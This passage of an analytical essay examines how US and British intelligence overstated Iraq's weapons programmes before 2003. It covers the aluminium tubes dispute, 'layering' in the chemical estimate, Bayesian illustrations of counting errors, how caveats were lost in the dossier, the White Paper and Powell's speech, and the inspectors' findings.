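The agencies on the CIA's side had borrowed from one another, so the two sides were less evenly matched than they seemed. The DIA found the CIA's presentation "very compelling" and copied its mistake about the walls of Zippe's centrifuge. The Army centre's analyst had never spoken to the Energy Department's analysts or read their papers. Iraq was copying the Medusa, an Italian rocket that used tubes of the same alloy and size, but he did not know its materials or measurements. The CIA also hired outside contractors,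 gave them its own material on 16 September 2002, and received a report supporting its view the next day. The contractors had consulted no other agency. Between July 2001 and July 2002 the CIA issued at least nine further reports on the tubes, none of which contained new evidence about their purpose.

The CIA also ran its own tests, without the Energy Department. In January 2003 it reported that a tube had spun successfully for two hours at 90,000 revolutions a minute, about the speed of a working centrifuge. After Energy analysts questioned this, the CIA issued a correction. In 31 tests, only one sample had run at that speed without apparent damage, for 65 minutes. A real centrifuge would have to run for years. When the committee asked why the CIA had left out the government's nuclear experts, its specialist answered, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

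Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet told the committee that he first learned of the dispute in September 2002. By then it had gone on for almost a year and a half.

The Energy Department rejected the evidence that the majority called "compelling", but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. It had earlier pointed to Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, Saddam's meetings with nuclear scientists and possible purchases of uranium from Niger.

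Only INR rejected the conclusion as well. It accepted that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant skills. But it thought the activities the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" for a full programme. It refused to give a date for an Iraqi bomb because that would have meant predicting when Iraq would finish work that nobody could see happening.

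The committee agreed with INR, and the details support that view. The estimate's claim that Iraq was expanding its nuclear laboratories, factories and buying networks rested on a report of one new office building and a planned polytechnic. Many of the scientists described as recently reassigned to Iraq's atomic energy commission had probably been there since at least 1996. The workers at a magnet factory who were said to be former centrifuge staff had come from a different enrichment project, and they were probably there because they knew about magnets.

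### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

In December 2000 the agencies had put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 metric tons or less. In October 2002 they put it at no less than 100 and possibly as much as 500, "much of it added in the last year". The old ceiling had become the floor. The Senate committee traced most of the increase to a tanker truck at an ammunition store in al Musayyib in the spring of 2002. The reasoning went like this:

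1. Iraq had used trucks of this type for decontamination when it moved chemical weapons before 1991, so there might be chemical weapons at the store.
2. Cargo trucks were coming and going, so Iraq was probably moving them.
3. If Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must recently have made the agent to fill them.
4. If it had resumed production, its stockpile must have grown.

The committee used the term "layering" for building a judgement on earlier judgements without carrying forward the uncertainty in those judgements. Every step was open to doubt. An INR analyst pointed out that the vehicle could also be a water truck for fire safety, which any ammunition depot needs. The third step did not follow even from what the agencies believed. They thought Iraq had kept some filled munitions from before 1991, so it could have been moving those without making anything new.

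Seven intelligence reports said that Iraq had resumed production, but analysts did not consider them highly reliable and told the committee that they had relied mainly on the truck. The upper figure of 500 tons was roughly what Iraq had held in 1991. An INR analyst thought the calculation had been done "very poorly" but did not dissent, because "up to" 500 tons was plausible. The DIA also found the wording cautious enough. All the agencies therefore signed the estimate, although no intelligence report had described such a stockpile.

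The biological judgement had the same structure, with Curveball's mobile laboratories as its bottom layer.

### The possibility that nobody examined

Analysts had some reason to expect hidden weapons, given Iraq's record and their own surprise in 1991. The WMD Commission accepted this as a reasonable hypothesis but found that it "hardened into a presumption", so that analysts in effect began to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. On the tubes, they asked whether Iraq could use them in centrifuges and paid too little attention to what the tubes suited best. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission observed that such a theory was almost impossible to disprove, because analysts could count both supporting and contradictory facts in its favour.

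The presumption also affected what the agencies collected. According to the Senate committee, their guidance to officers who ran human sources was to find out how much Iraq was making and where it was hiding the weapons, and never to focus on whether Iraq had them. Sources who described active programmes seemed valuable, while those who denied that any existed seemed to be lying or badly informed. The agencies had formal methods for challenging an assumption, such as appointing a "red team" to argue the other side, but the committee found no sign that anyone had used them on this question.

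The committee called all this "group think", a term the psychologist Irving Janis popularised in the 1970s for the way members of a group can reach bad decisions by conforming to what they take to be its consensus. The term fits the quarrel over the tubes poorly, because the analysts disagreed with each other. But they were arguing about one piece of evidence, and only INR went on to argue that the nuclear case as a whole was weak. The term fits better on chemical weapons, where no agency dissented.

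British analysts worked separately and wrote more carefully, but they started from much the same assumption. The Iraq Inquiry found that the JIC's assessments reflected uncertainty about the details of Iraq's activities but rested on an "ingrained belief" that Iraq had kept chemical and biological capabilities and was hiding them. Nothing in the assessments before July 2002 would have led a minister to question that belief. The inquiry also found that neither the JIC nor policy-makers ever identified and examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons or programmes.

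This omission was damaging because evidence supports a belief only if it would be less likely were the belief false, and nobody can judge that without imagining the alternative. Even without banned weapons, an Iraq with a proud dictator, a hostile neighbour and strict sanctions might have obstructed inspectors, bought ordinary goods through front companies and found jobs for its old weapons scientists. Much of what analysts took as signs of a weapons programme would have looked similar whether or not one existed.

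### The errors in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such mistakes can matter. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if Iraq has weapons, divided by the probability of seeing it if Iraq has none. A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help decide the question. Odds of 3 to 1 are the same as a probability of 75%. The figures below are illustrative. They show the effect of each error and do not estimate what anyone should have believed about Iraq.

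**Counting one source three times.** Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Iraq has weapons, then receives three independent reports, each three times as likely if Iraq has weapons as if it doesn't. The odds become 1 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If all three reports repeat one informant, only the first should count, so the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, and the chance of being wrong is seven times as high. The agencies' agreement about the tubes was similar in some respects.

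**Throwing away denials.** Suppose instead that the analyst hears from six independent informants. Three say that Iraq has weapons and three say that it does not. An informant says yes 60% of the time if the weapons exist and 20% of the time if they do not, so each yes again triples the odds. Each denial should halve them, because informants would deny the weapons 40% of the time if they existed and 80% of the time if they did not. Starting from even odds, counting all six reports gives odds of 27 to 8, or a probability of about 77%. An analyst who dismisses the denials as lies counts only the three yeses and gets about 96%.

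**Forgetting the earlier steps.** Suppose an argument is a chain of four inferences, like the one that began with the truck, and each step has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The whole chain then has a 41% chance of holding (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A reader who sees only the last step will think the argument is about twice as strong as it is. The conclusion could still be true for another reason, but that would need separate evidence.

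An analyst who expects weapons to be well hidden should learn little from searches that find nothing. An analyst who is 90% sure that Iraq has weapons holds odds of 9 to 1. Inspectors then make five independent searches and find nothing. If each search had an even chance of finding hidden weapons, each empty one halves the odds, which fall to 9 to 32, a probability of 22%. If the analyst expects concealment to succeed nine times in ten, each empty search cuts the odds by only 10%, and the probability after all five is still 84%.

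Either expectation about concealment could be sensible, because a few artillery shells are much easier to hide than a factory. But the conclusion here depends almost entirely on which one analysts choose, so that choice needs its own evidence. The Senate committee found that intelligence did show Iraq hiding some things, but did not make clear what or why. Even if analysts expect concealment, an empty search can never make weapons more likely, because every search would come up empty if Iraq had none. At most, it leaves their likelihood unchanged. Analysts who treated a lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its programmes came close to counting it as evidence of weapons.

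### Would better analysis have given a different answer?

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist who wrote about the Iraq failure in 2006 and in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), accepted many of these criticisms, including that analysts had not tested alternatives and had ignored negative evidence. But he argued that the inquiries relied too heavily on hindsight and assumed that a wrong answer must have come from bad reasoning. He thought that, given what the agencies knew, it was more plausible that Saddam had kept weapons programmes than that he had given them up while continuing to behave as if he had something to hide. In his view, sound analysis would still have judged weapons likely, but with less confidence.

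The WMD Commission took a similar view, saying that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and, above all, franker about what they did not know. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, was much harsher. In remarks quoted by RFE/RL, he said the assessments were mistaken and "also unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available intelligence". But his committee's report called it reasonable to believe that Iraq had kept old weapons.

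Much of this disagreement comes from treating "weapons" as a single question. Jervis has a strong case on old chemical stocks. UN inspectors had been unable to account for more than 1,500 metric tons of ingredients for chemical agents and some 550 shells filled with mustard agent, which was still fit for use in 1998. But the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) suggests that analysts had failed to track how far the old stocks had decayed, and may have assumed that anything without absolute proof of destruction still existed. The agencies had judged in 2000 that mustard was the only agent likely to have lasted. A careful analyst in 2002 could fairly have said that Iraq probably had some ageing mustard shells, which is a much weaker claim than that it had 500 tons of agent, much of it new.

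The argument is weaker for new production. In early 1999 several agencies described Iraq's chemical production as largely dormant, and in 2000 they had seen no sign of large-scale production since the Gulf War, though they could not rule out small amounts. Without the truck, little reliable evidence supported a stronger claim in 2002. The biological case without Curveball similarly rested mostly on rebuilt facilities and research that had legitimate uses.

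Jervis's argument is weak on nuclear weapons. Until the end of 2001 the agencies jointly judged that Iraq did not appear to have restarted its programme, and they changed that view mainly because of the aluminium tubes. INR reached a different conclusion from the same evidence in 2002, so doing so did not require hindsight. "Saddam wants a bomb, but we see no real programme" differs in substance, not only in confidence, from "Iraq will probably have a bomb this decade".

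Jervis's argument works best for October 2002, before inspectors returned to Iraq, because each later search gave analysts a chance to revise their odds.

It is harder to say whether lower confidence would have changed what leaders did. A president who fears a nuclear attack might act on a much smaller probability than the estimate implied. Kerr notes that it is unclear how much, if at all, the estimate influenced officials, since Vice President Dick Cheney had claimed before the agencies finished it that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The estimate may have mattered more to Congress, whose members had asked for it to help them decide on the use of force. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*, Roberts acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had had correct information. He thought there might instead have been an air campaign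 like those in Bosnia and Kosovo.

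## How warnings were lost between the assessments and the public case for war

The JIC's assessments and the October estimate were secret documents written for readers who had seen many others like them. In the autumn of 2002 both governments turned them into papers for the public, then drew on them for speeches. Many of the analysts' caveats disappeared in the process. Officials had a reason for most of the changes, and some of the reasons were innocent, but together the changes made limited intelligence look much stronger than it was.

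### What the JIC told ministers

In March 2002 the JIC called its intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". Two further assessments before the dossier were mainly for military planning. The first, dated 21 August, considered how Saddam might respond to an American-led attack, and the second, dated 9 September, considered how he might use chemical and biological weapons. Planners have to prepare for the worst, and the Butler Review accepted that it would have been grossly irresponsible to send troops into battle on the assumption that Iraq had no such weapons.

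The August assessment therefore took Iraq's chemical and biological weapons largely for granted. The JIC relied on one informant's report and otherwise on its own judgement. In September it went further, and its first key judgement was that Iraq "has a chemical and biological weapons capability". Four new reports from three sources encouraged this firmer tone:

- The first passed on the views of several senior Iraqis, most of whom only assumed that Iraq had chemical weapons.
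- The second and third came from one man, who reported that chemical production was "common knowledge" in his circle. One of his reports largely duplicated the other.
- The fourth described mobile fermentation equipment, supposedly for making a protein supplement. The informant was suspicious of it but did not connect it with biological weapons. The JIC nevertheless treated his report as confirming the refugee's story about mobile laboratories.

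Butler's committee thought this was a thin basis for such firm judgements. It also noticed that the JIC had ignored a passage in one report suggesting that most Iraqi leaders doubted they could use such weapons at all.

The September assessment did warn that intelligence "remains limited" and that much of the paper rested on judgement. But the warning was in the main text and not in the key judgements, so even ministers had to read past the front page to find it. The Intelligence and Security Committee later complained about this omission.

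### The dossier

Blair commissioned the dossier on 3 September, after a summer of press speculation that war was imminent. Officials had three weeks to write it, because Parliament was returning early for a debate on the 24th. They were finishing the 9 September assessment around the same time and reused its judgements in shortened form, so precautionary judgements written for soldiers became part of a general account of Iraq for the public.

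The table compares the JIC papers that Butler's committee published with the British government's dossier *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Blair's foreword to it, and what he told MPs on the day it appeared.

| | JIC assessments, 2002 | Body of the dossier | Blair |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much officials knew | They "know little" about Iraq's chemical and biological work since late 1998 (21 August). "Intelligence remains limited" (9 September). | Intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gives "a fuller picture". | The intelligence picture is "extensive, detailed and authoritative" (to MPs). |
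| Chemical and biological production | Recent intelligence "indicates" that it is taking place (9 September). | The JIC judges that Iraq has "continued to produce chemical and biological agents". | It is "beyond doubt" that Saddam has "continued to produce chemical and biological weapons" (foreword). |
| Mobile laboratories | Iraq has mobile equipment that "could" produce biological agents (9 September). | Iraq has "developed mobile laboratories for military use". | "Present intelligence confirms that it has now got such facilities" (to MPs). |
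| Readiness | Munitions "could be" ready for firing within 20 to 45 minutes (9 September). | Iraq's military "are able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes". | Some weapons could be "ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them" (foreword). |
| Nuclear weapons | There is "very little intelligence", but the JIC judges that Iraq is pursuing a programme (15 March). | Iraq "continues to work on developing nuclear weapons", but cannot make one while sanctions remain effective. | It is "beyond doubt" that Saddam's efforts continue (foreword). |

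Butler's committee found that the statements in the body of the dossier generally matched the JIC's judgements and went to the outer limits of the intelligence, but not beyond them. Its main criticism was that the dossier left out the warnings in the original assessments, which ministers could read but the public could not.

The dossier's opening chapter, on the role of intelligence, could have supplied the missing warnings but may have made things worse. Readers learned there that the government had to limit the detail it published to protect its sources, and they could easily conclude that ministers had better evidence in reserve. Butler's committee, which had read the secret material, found that the published judgements already went to the limit of what it could support.

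The Iraq Inquiry also criticised the dossier's loose vocabulary. The dossier used "programme" both for a real effort to extend a missile's range and for nuclear activities that did not amount to a programme in any meaningful sense. "Weapons of mass destruction" could mean a battlefield mustard gas shell or a long-range missile with a chemical warhead.

When the dossier came out, many people thought it cautious, even dull, and few found it alarmist. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, read it as a case for inspections. Sir Richard Dearlove told the Iraq Inquiry that he was happy with it as a statement of what officials then believed. But he also said he had long worried that they lacked "a very substantive picture from intelligence", and that the substantive picture came from historical material. This was a serious concession because Blair had presented the dossier to MPs as evidence of what Iraq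 was doing in 2002.

### "Beyond doubt"

On 16 September Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, produced a draft of the foreword in which Blair said he believed the government's sources had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. In the published version, Blair said he believed "the assessed intelligence" had established this, a phrase that referred directly to the JIC's work.

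The JIC had not gone that far, according to the Iraq Inquiry. It had judged that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological agents, which are the harmful substances. A weapon also needs a munition to carry the agent, and the JIC did not claim anywhere in the body of the dossier that Iraq had continued to produce weapons. As nuclear evidence, the JIC had pointed to attempts to buy technology and uranium and to the recall of specialists, but these did not establish beyond doubt that Iraq was still working on a bomb.

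The inquiry concluded that resting the claim on what Blair believed showed that his beliefs differed from the JIC's judgements, though it did not question his sincerity or his right to argue for his policy. Few readers would have spotted the difference, because the foreword introduced a document that carried the JIC's authority. The JIC should have made the difference clear itself, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. The JIC owned the dossier, and Downing Street had sought its views on the foreword through Scarlett and expected it to raise any concerns. This criticism does not depend on hindsight, since anyone with both texts could have compared them in September 2002.

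An early draft of the foreword also acknowledged that Saddam could not launch a nuclear attack on London. The Intelligence and Security Committee thought it unfortunate that this acknowledgement was removed.

The dossier influenced policy after its publication because the government used its description of Iraq as a baseline for judging Iraq's later statements and the inspectors' results. The Iraq Inquiry contrasted this with starting from the questions that earlier inspectors had left open, including what had happened to the material they could not account for. Using the dossier as the baseline made an Iraqi denial look like a lie rather than an answer to those questions that inspectors could check.

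### The American White Paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies completed their secret estimate, the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that became known as the White Paper. A committee of senior White House, Pentagon and State Department officials had asked for it in May, long before anyone requested an estimate. By September the draft still lacked a strong summary, so intelligence officials borrowed the estimate's key judgements and made the paper its unclassified equivalent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the two:

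| Secret estimate | White Paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", probably including the same four |
| The agencies "have little specific information" on the chemical stockpile, which is probably between 100 and 500 metric tons | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons" |
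| The Department of Energy thinks the aluminium tubes are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" the tubes are probably for conventional weapons; no agency named |
| INR has an alternative view on whether Iraq will have a nuclear weapon this decade | Omitted |
| Air Force intelligence thinks Iraq's new drone is mainly for reconnaissance | Omitted; "most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents |
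| Iraq might attack the United States with biological weapons if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq can deliver biological agents, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland"; no conditions given |

The intelligence officer in charge of the paper told the committee that he had removed "we judge" and "we assess" only for reasons of style. He did not know whether the paper would name the agencies as its authors, and if it didn't, "we" would not refer to anyone. He also assumed that readers would take anything under the heading "key judgments" as a judgement. His explanation is believable, but he could have kept the uncertainty without using "we". The committee found a similar paper from 1998 that used "we" only once and still had plenty of words like "probably" and "apparently".

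Officials had a security reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. If Iraq learned that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could use that as a cover story. But the White Paper had already made public the view that they were for conventional weapons, and leaving out the names kept readers from learning that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. The estimate's phrase "most agencies" was also misleading, because it included two agencies that collect intelligence but do not weigh evidence from all sources. The four agencies that do weigh all sources were evenly split.

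The Senate committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their own judgements to the public by removing the caveats. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had compared the same texts that March and found that some of the changes made the agencies look more confident and more united than they were. The estimate itself had already overstated what the analysts knew, and the White Paper overstated it further.

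The National Security Archive (2010), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, argues that the British and American governments regularly coordinated their assessments and sometimes played down disagreements to strengthen the case for war. The two governments certainly consulted each other, but that does not show that either published claims it knew to be false. Both Hutton and Butler rejected that charge against the British government.

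### Uranium from Africa

The British government claimed in the dossier that Iraq had "sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". Iraqi officials had visited Niger in early 1999, and uranium ore accounts for almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. In 2002 more sources told Britain that the officials had gone to negotiate a purchase, though the sources disagreed about whether Niger had agreed to sell. Britain also had separate intelligence about Iraqi inquiries in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Blair told MPs that he did not know whether Iraq had bought any uranium, so in this case an important caveat did reach Parliament.

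The CIA's position was inconsistent. It advised the British to be careful about suggesting that Iraq had obtained uranium, but agreed there was evidence that Iraq had sought it, and the October estimate contained a similar claim. Yet the agency objected when the White House put the claim into a draft of Bush's 7 October speech in Cincinnati. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA sent two faxes, and Tenet telephoned Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser. The agency thought the evidence was weak and argued that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium ore, and the White House took the claim out.

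The second argument was weaker than the first. Iraq's existing stock was under international supervision, so a secret programme would have needed a new supply, as the Butler Review pointed out.

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, Bush said the British government had learned that Saddam had recently sought "significant quantities of uranium" from Africa. This time nobody at the CIA asked the White House to remove the claim, and Tenet had not read the draft. Attributing the claim to Britain let Bush make it even though the CIA had advised him in October not to.

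In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency announced that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were forgeries. Butler's committee still judged Britain's claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa "well-founded", because Britain had not had the forged documents when it made its assessment and several other sources supported the claim. The committee reached the same judgment about Bush's statement of the claim in his State of the Union address.

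The verdict means that Britain had credible intelligence that Iraq had sought uranium, but it leaves open whether Iraq had done so. The Iraqi ambassador who visited Niger told the atomic energy agency that he had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. Extracts from his travel report supported his account, although the agency could not rule out that Iraq had sought uranium at some point. The verdict also does not settle whether Bush should have made the claim, because Americans listening to him would reasonably assume that their own agencies stood behind it. In July 2003 Tenet said publicly that the claim should never have been in the speech.

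### Powell at the United Nations

Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 was the most detailed public presentation of the American case. He spent several days at CIA headquarters going through the draft. Memos reproduced in the 2004 report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence show that INR, his own department's intelligence bureau, marked 38 claims in an early draft as weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's team removed or changed 28 of them. He left out the uranium claim and told the council that experts disagreed about the tubes.

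But Powell also told the council that he was giving it "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". For the mobile laboratories he cited Curveball, without naming him, and three informants who seemed to support Curveball's account, one of them a known fabricator. He showed pictures of what he called decontamination vehicles as signs of chemical weapons, although INR had warned that such vehicles were water trucks with legitimate uses. He also showed a photograph of a site in northern Iraq where a group linked to al-Qaeda was making poisons. He acknowledged that the area was outside Saddam's control, but claimed that Baghdad had an agent among the group's leaders. The Butler Review records that the JIC had found contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda but no evidence of co-operation.

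The Senate committee concluded that much of what the CIA supplied or approved for the speech was overstated, misleading or incorrect. Powell's review caught many claims that his analysts could recognise as weak from the draft and their own knowledge, but it could not catch a claim like Curveball's, because the main grounds for doubt were in files and conversations that nobody had shared with him. At Powell's request, Tenet sat behind him on camera during the speech.

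### The Senate's comparison of 2008

The Senate Intelligence Committee's first report dealt with the agencies. Senators argued for years about how to investigate the more partisan question of whether officials had gone beyond what the agencies told them. The committee approved its report on that question, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*, by ten votes to five and published it on 5 June 2008.

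The committee examined Powell's speech, three by Bush and one by Cheney, along with other statements senior officials made between the summer of 2002 and March 2003. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee compared them with hundreds of finished intelligence papers from before the invasion and reached 16 conclusions. It did not use the post-war findings to judge the statements, so a claim could be false and still count as substantiated.

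Many of the officials' claims about weapons matched what the agencies had told them, which was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was pursuing a nuclear bomb. But officials often sounded more certain than the agencies. In *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008), the committee's Democratic chairman, told the Senate that officials had left out caveats and dissents, including those of the Energy Department and INR.

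The committee found other claims unsupported or misleading:

- Bush and Powell suggested that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership, or that Iraq had given al-Qaeda weapons training. The intelligence did not substantiate this.
- Bush and Cheney suggested that Saddam was prepared to give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists for attacks on the United States. The intelligence contradicted this, the only claim on which the committee's finding was so strong.
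- Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that Iraq had weapons facilities buried too deep for conventional air strikes. The intelligence did not substantiate this.
- Cheney repeatedly claimed that Mohamed Atta, one of the September 11 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The agencies never confirmed the meeting.
- Bush and Cheney's statements about Iraq after the war did not reflect the agencies' concerns. Cheney predicted that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators, while the CIA and DIA had warned of serious resistance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*.
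- Before the October estimate, Bush and Cheney spoke about chemical weapons production without conveying the agencies' uncertainty about whether Iraq had resumed it.

Officials therefore strayed furthest from the assessments when they spoke about terrorism and the aftermath of the war, where the agencies had been more sceptical. In June 2002 the CIA's counterterrorism centre wrote a paper that was openly "purposefully aggressive in seeking to draw connections" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The head of analysis had asked the writers to stretch the evidence as far as it would go, and the agency's regional analysts did not endorse the result. Even this paper included a view that there was "no conclusive evidence of cooperation on specific terrorist operations".

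A statement could also mislead even if every word was defensible. In Cincinnati, Bush warned that the final proof of the Iraqi threat "could come in the form of a mushroom cloud". In *Wyden Releases Additional Views on Senate Intelligence Report*, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the committee, objected that listeners would infer Iraq had nuclear weapons or soon would. In the October estimate, analysts did not expect an Iraqi bomb before 2007.

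Four Republicans, led by the committee's vice chairman, Christopher Bond, wrote a dissent. They complained that the majority had refused to examine similar statements by the Clinton administration and by Democrats in Congress, and they quoted several, including some by Rockefeller. They also objected that the officials concerned had no chance to respond. Bond accused the Democrats of cherry-picking information and distorting what policymakers had said.

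The first complaint has some force as a charge of partisanship, but it is not evidence for the unsupported claims. Rockefeller answered that legislators had less access to intelligence and that the president and his advisers, not Congress, were pushing for an invasion. The complaint about the right to respond is stronger. Officials saw raw reports and heard briefings as well as reading finished papers, so an official might have been able to identify a source the committee had missed. Partly for this reason, it matters that the committee made no finding about why anyone had made an unsupported claim. Two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, voted for the report despite some misgivings.

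### Assessment and advocacy

An intelligence assessment is meant to set out what the evidence supports, how strongly it does so, and what evidence points the other way. Advocates select and arrange evidence to persuade. Governments need both assessment and advocacy, but the Iraq Inquiry called them fundamentally different and agreed with Butler that combining them in the dossier was a mistake.

The people responsible for the dossier disagreed about whether it was meant to make a case. Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, told Butler's committee that it was meant both to provide information and to "make a case" for other countries to take Iraq seriously. Scarlett told the Hutton Inquiry that it was in no sense designed to make a case for anything. Both aims were reasonable, but the caveats that are essential in a document meant only to inform weaken one that is also meant to make a case.

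The government also wanted the JIC's reputation for objectivity behind the dossier. On 9 September Campbell wrote to Scarlett that it must be, and be seen to be, the work of Scarlett and his team, because "its credibility depends fundamentally on that". The JIC accepted ownership, hoping to keep the text within its own judgements, but the JIC's name encouraged readers to trust those judgements more than the evidence justified. Butler's committee concluded that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear" and that making the JIC's authorship public had been an error, though it held no single official responsible.

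The government had other ways to publish intelligence. A year earlier it had set out the evidence that al-Qaeda was responsible for the September 11 attacks without mentioning the JIC, though far fewer people had doubted that case. The JIC could also have published a separate assessment with all its caveats and left ministers to make their own argument. Butler's committee acknowledged that this might be less persuasive, but considered that a necessary consequence of using a JIC assessment.

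Secrecy gave the advocates of war another advantage. An American president can declassify intelligence at will, while anyone who leaks the rest risks prosecution. A senator who had read the secret dissent on the tubes could not freely quote it in reply. Rockefeller accused the Bush administration of exploiting this advantage by releasing reports that supported its policy and withholding those that did not.

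According to the Iraq Inquiry, the widespread belief that the dossier had overstated the evidence did lasting damage to trust in government statements, particularly those that rely on intelligence outsiders cannot verify. The inquiry warned that future governments might find it harder to win support for military action when their evidence is incomplete, as intelligence usually is. Even a government whose warning was accurate and properly caveated would face this problem, because people who cannot check the evidence have to judge it partly by what happened last time.

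## What ministers and legislators could still have tested

A leader who cannot question an informant can still check some of what the informant's reports imply. If the reports place weapons at a particular site, inspectors can visit it, and UN inspectors were back in Iraq from late November 2002. A minister can also ask what the weapons could do and how soon, and whether other governments with similar intelligence agree.

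### What the inspectors found

In a little under four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors. It found no usable chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq was making any. Its main discovery was that the Al Samoud 2, a missile Iraq had declared, could fly further than the UN allowed. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 70 of these missiles. They also found two chambers for casting large rocket motors and a few old, empty chemical munitions. By mid-February they had tested three-quarters of their 300 or so chemical and biological samples, and the results matched what Iraq had declared.

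Britain gave the inspectors about 30 pieces of intelligence on 19 sites, and Butler's committee traced what became of them. The inspectors examined nine of the sites, at least in part. They found 223 illegally imported missile engines at one site, papers on the nuclear programme from 1991 at a scientist's home, and only conventional munitions at a third site. They found no banned weapons at the others. One informant's leads matched the discoveries reasonably well, but the other informants' leads do not seem to have produced anything.

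SIS told Downing Street on 12 February that its strike rate was low but that British intelligence was behind two of UNMOVIC's three finds so far. This counted in its favour, but the finds supported the claims that Iraq was breaking the missile rules and had hidden old documents. They did not support the claims about chemical and biological stocks, which mattered far more to the case for war. Ministers could have sorted the results by type of weapon without any secret knowledge.

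Hans Blix reported to the Security Council on 14 February that many banned items were still unaccounted for, but warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". In the closed session that followed, Jack Straw argued that without evidence of their destruction "we had to work on the basis that it existed". This was defensible as a statement of Iraq's duties, because the UN had required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed. But it was a poor guide to whether the weapons existed, because records could be missing whether Iraq had hidden the weapons or destroyed them in 1991.

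Blix was franker with Blair by phone six days later. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he said the intelligence he had received was "not all that compelling" and that Iraq might not have many weapons after all. He thought it would be "paradoxical and absurd" for 250,000 troops to invade and find very little. Blair replied that "our intelligence was clear that Saddam had reconstituted his WMD programme".

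On 7 March Blix told the council that his teams had met relatively few difficulties and could inspect sites across Iraq without notice. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said he had found no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear work. Sir Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, conceded in private talks that day that there was "no real evidence of non-compliance on the nuclear weapons file". He added that Britain was sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and that inspectors could not find them because Iraq had hidden them.

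### The reassessment that never happened

Butler's committee was "surprised" that neither officials nor intelligence agencies formally re-evaluated the intelligence as inspectors kept finding little. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the JIC should have reassessed its judgements after Blix's report of 14 February or, at the latest, after his report of 7 March.

The British and American governments had earlier opportunities to test their intelligence. Iraq published a detailed rebuttal of the dossier in October 2002, which British officials dismissed as "long on rhetoric and short on detail". They did not consider how risky it would be for Iraq to issue specific denials that inspectors might soon disprove. In December Iraq delivered a declaration of almost 12,000 pages. The JIC produced what it called an initial assessment on 18 December and never followed it up. On 3 January Sir John Scarlett,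 its chairman, and Sir David Manning, Blair's foreign policy adviser, discussed which of the committee's standing judgements needed retesting, but left out those on Iraq's weapons programmes. Mauroni (2016), in *Chilcot and Opening Old Wounds on WMD Intel*, notes that nobody in Washington asked for an update to the October estimate in the five months before the invasion.

One reason was that officials were reading many reports about Iraqi concealment. The JIC wrote two full assessments of it in this period but did not review its judgement that there were weapons to conceal. Over four-fifths of the influential informant reports on the subject came from two sources. Tim Dowse, who ran the Foreign Office's non-proliferation department, told the Iraq Inquiry that new reports arrived every few days and strengthened officials' confidence. He accepted that the JIC might have found them "not very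 strong" if it had put them through its usual analysis.

Officials also read ambiguous evidence as a sign of concealment. When a report in late November said Saddam was confident inspectors would find nothing, they took it to mean he trusted his hiding places. On 30 January Scarlett wrote that he was struck by Iraq's ability to run such a complex deception without major slip-ups. A simpler explanation was that Iraq had much less to hide.

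By 18 February, SIS's own records described the source of the September reports on chemical and biological production as having lied to it over a period of time, but SIS did not tell Downing Street. A proper review might also have brought this out, because anyone who re-examined the grounds for believing that production was under way would have had to ask about that source.

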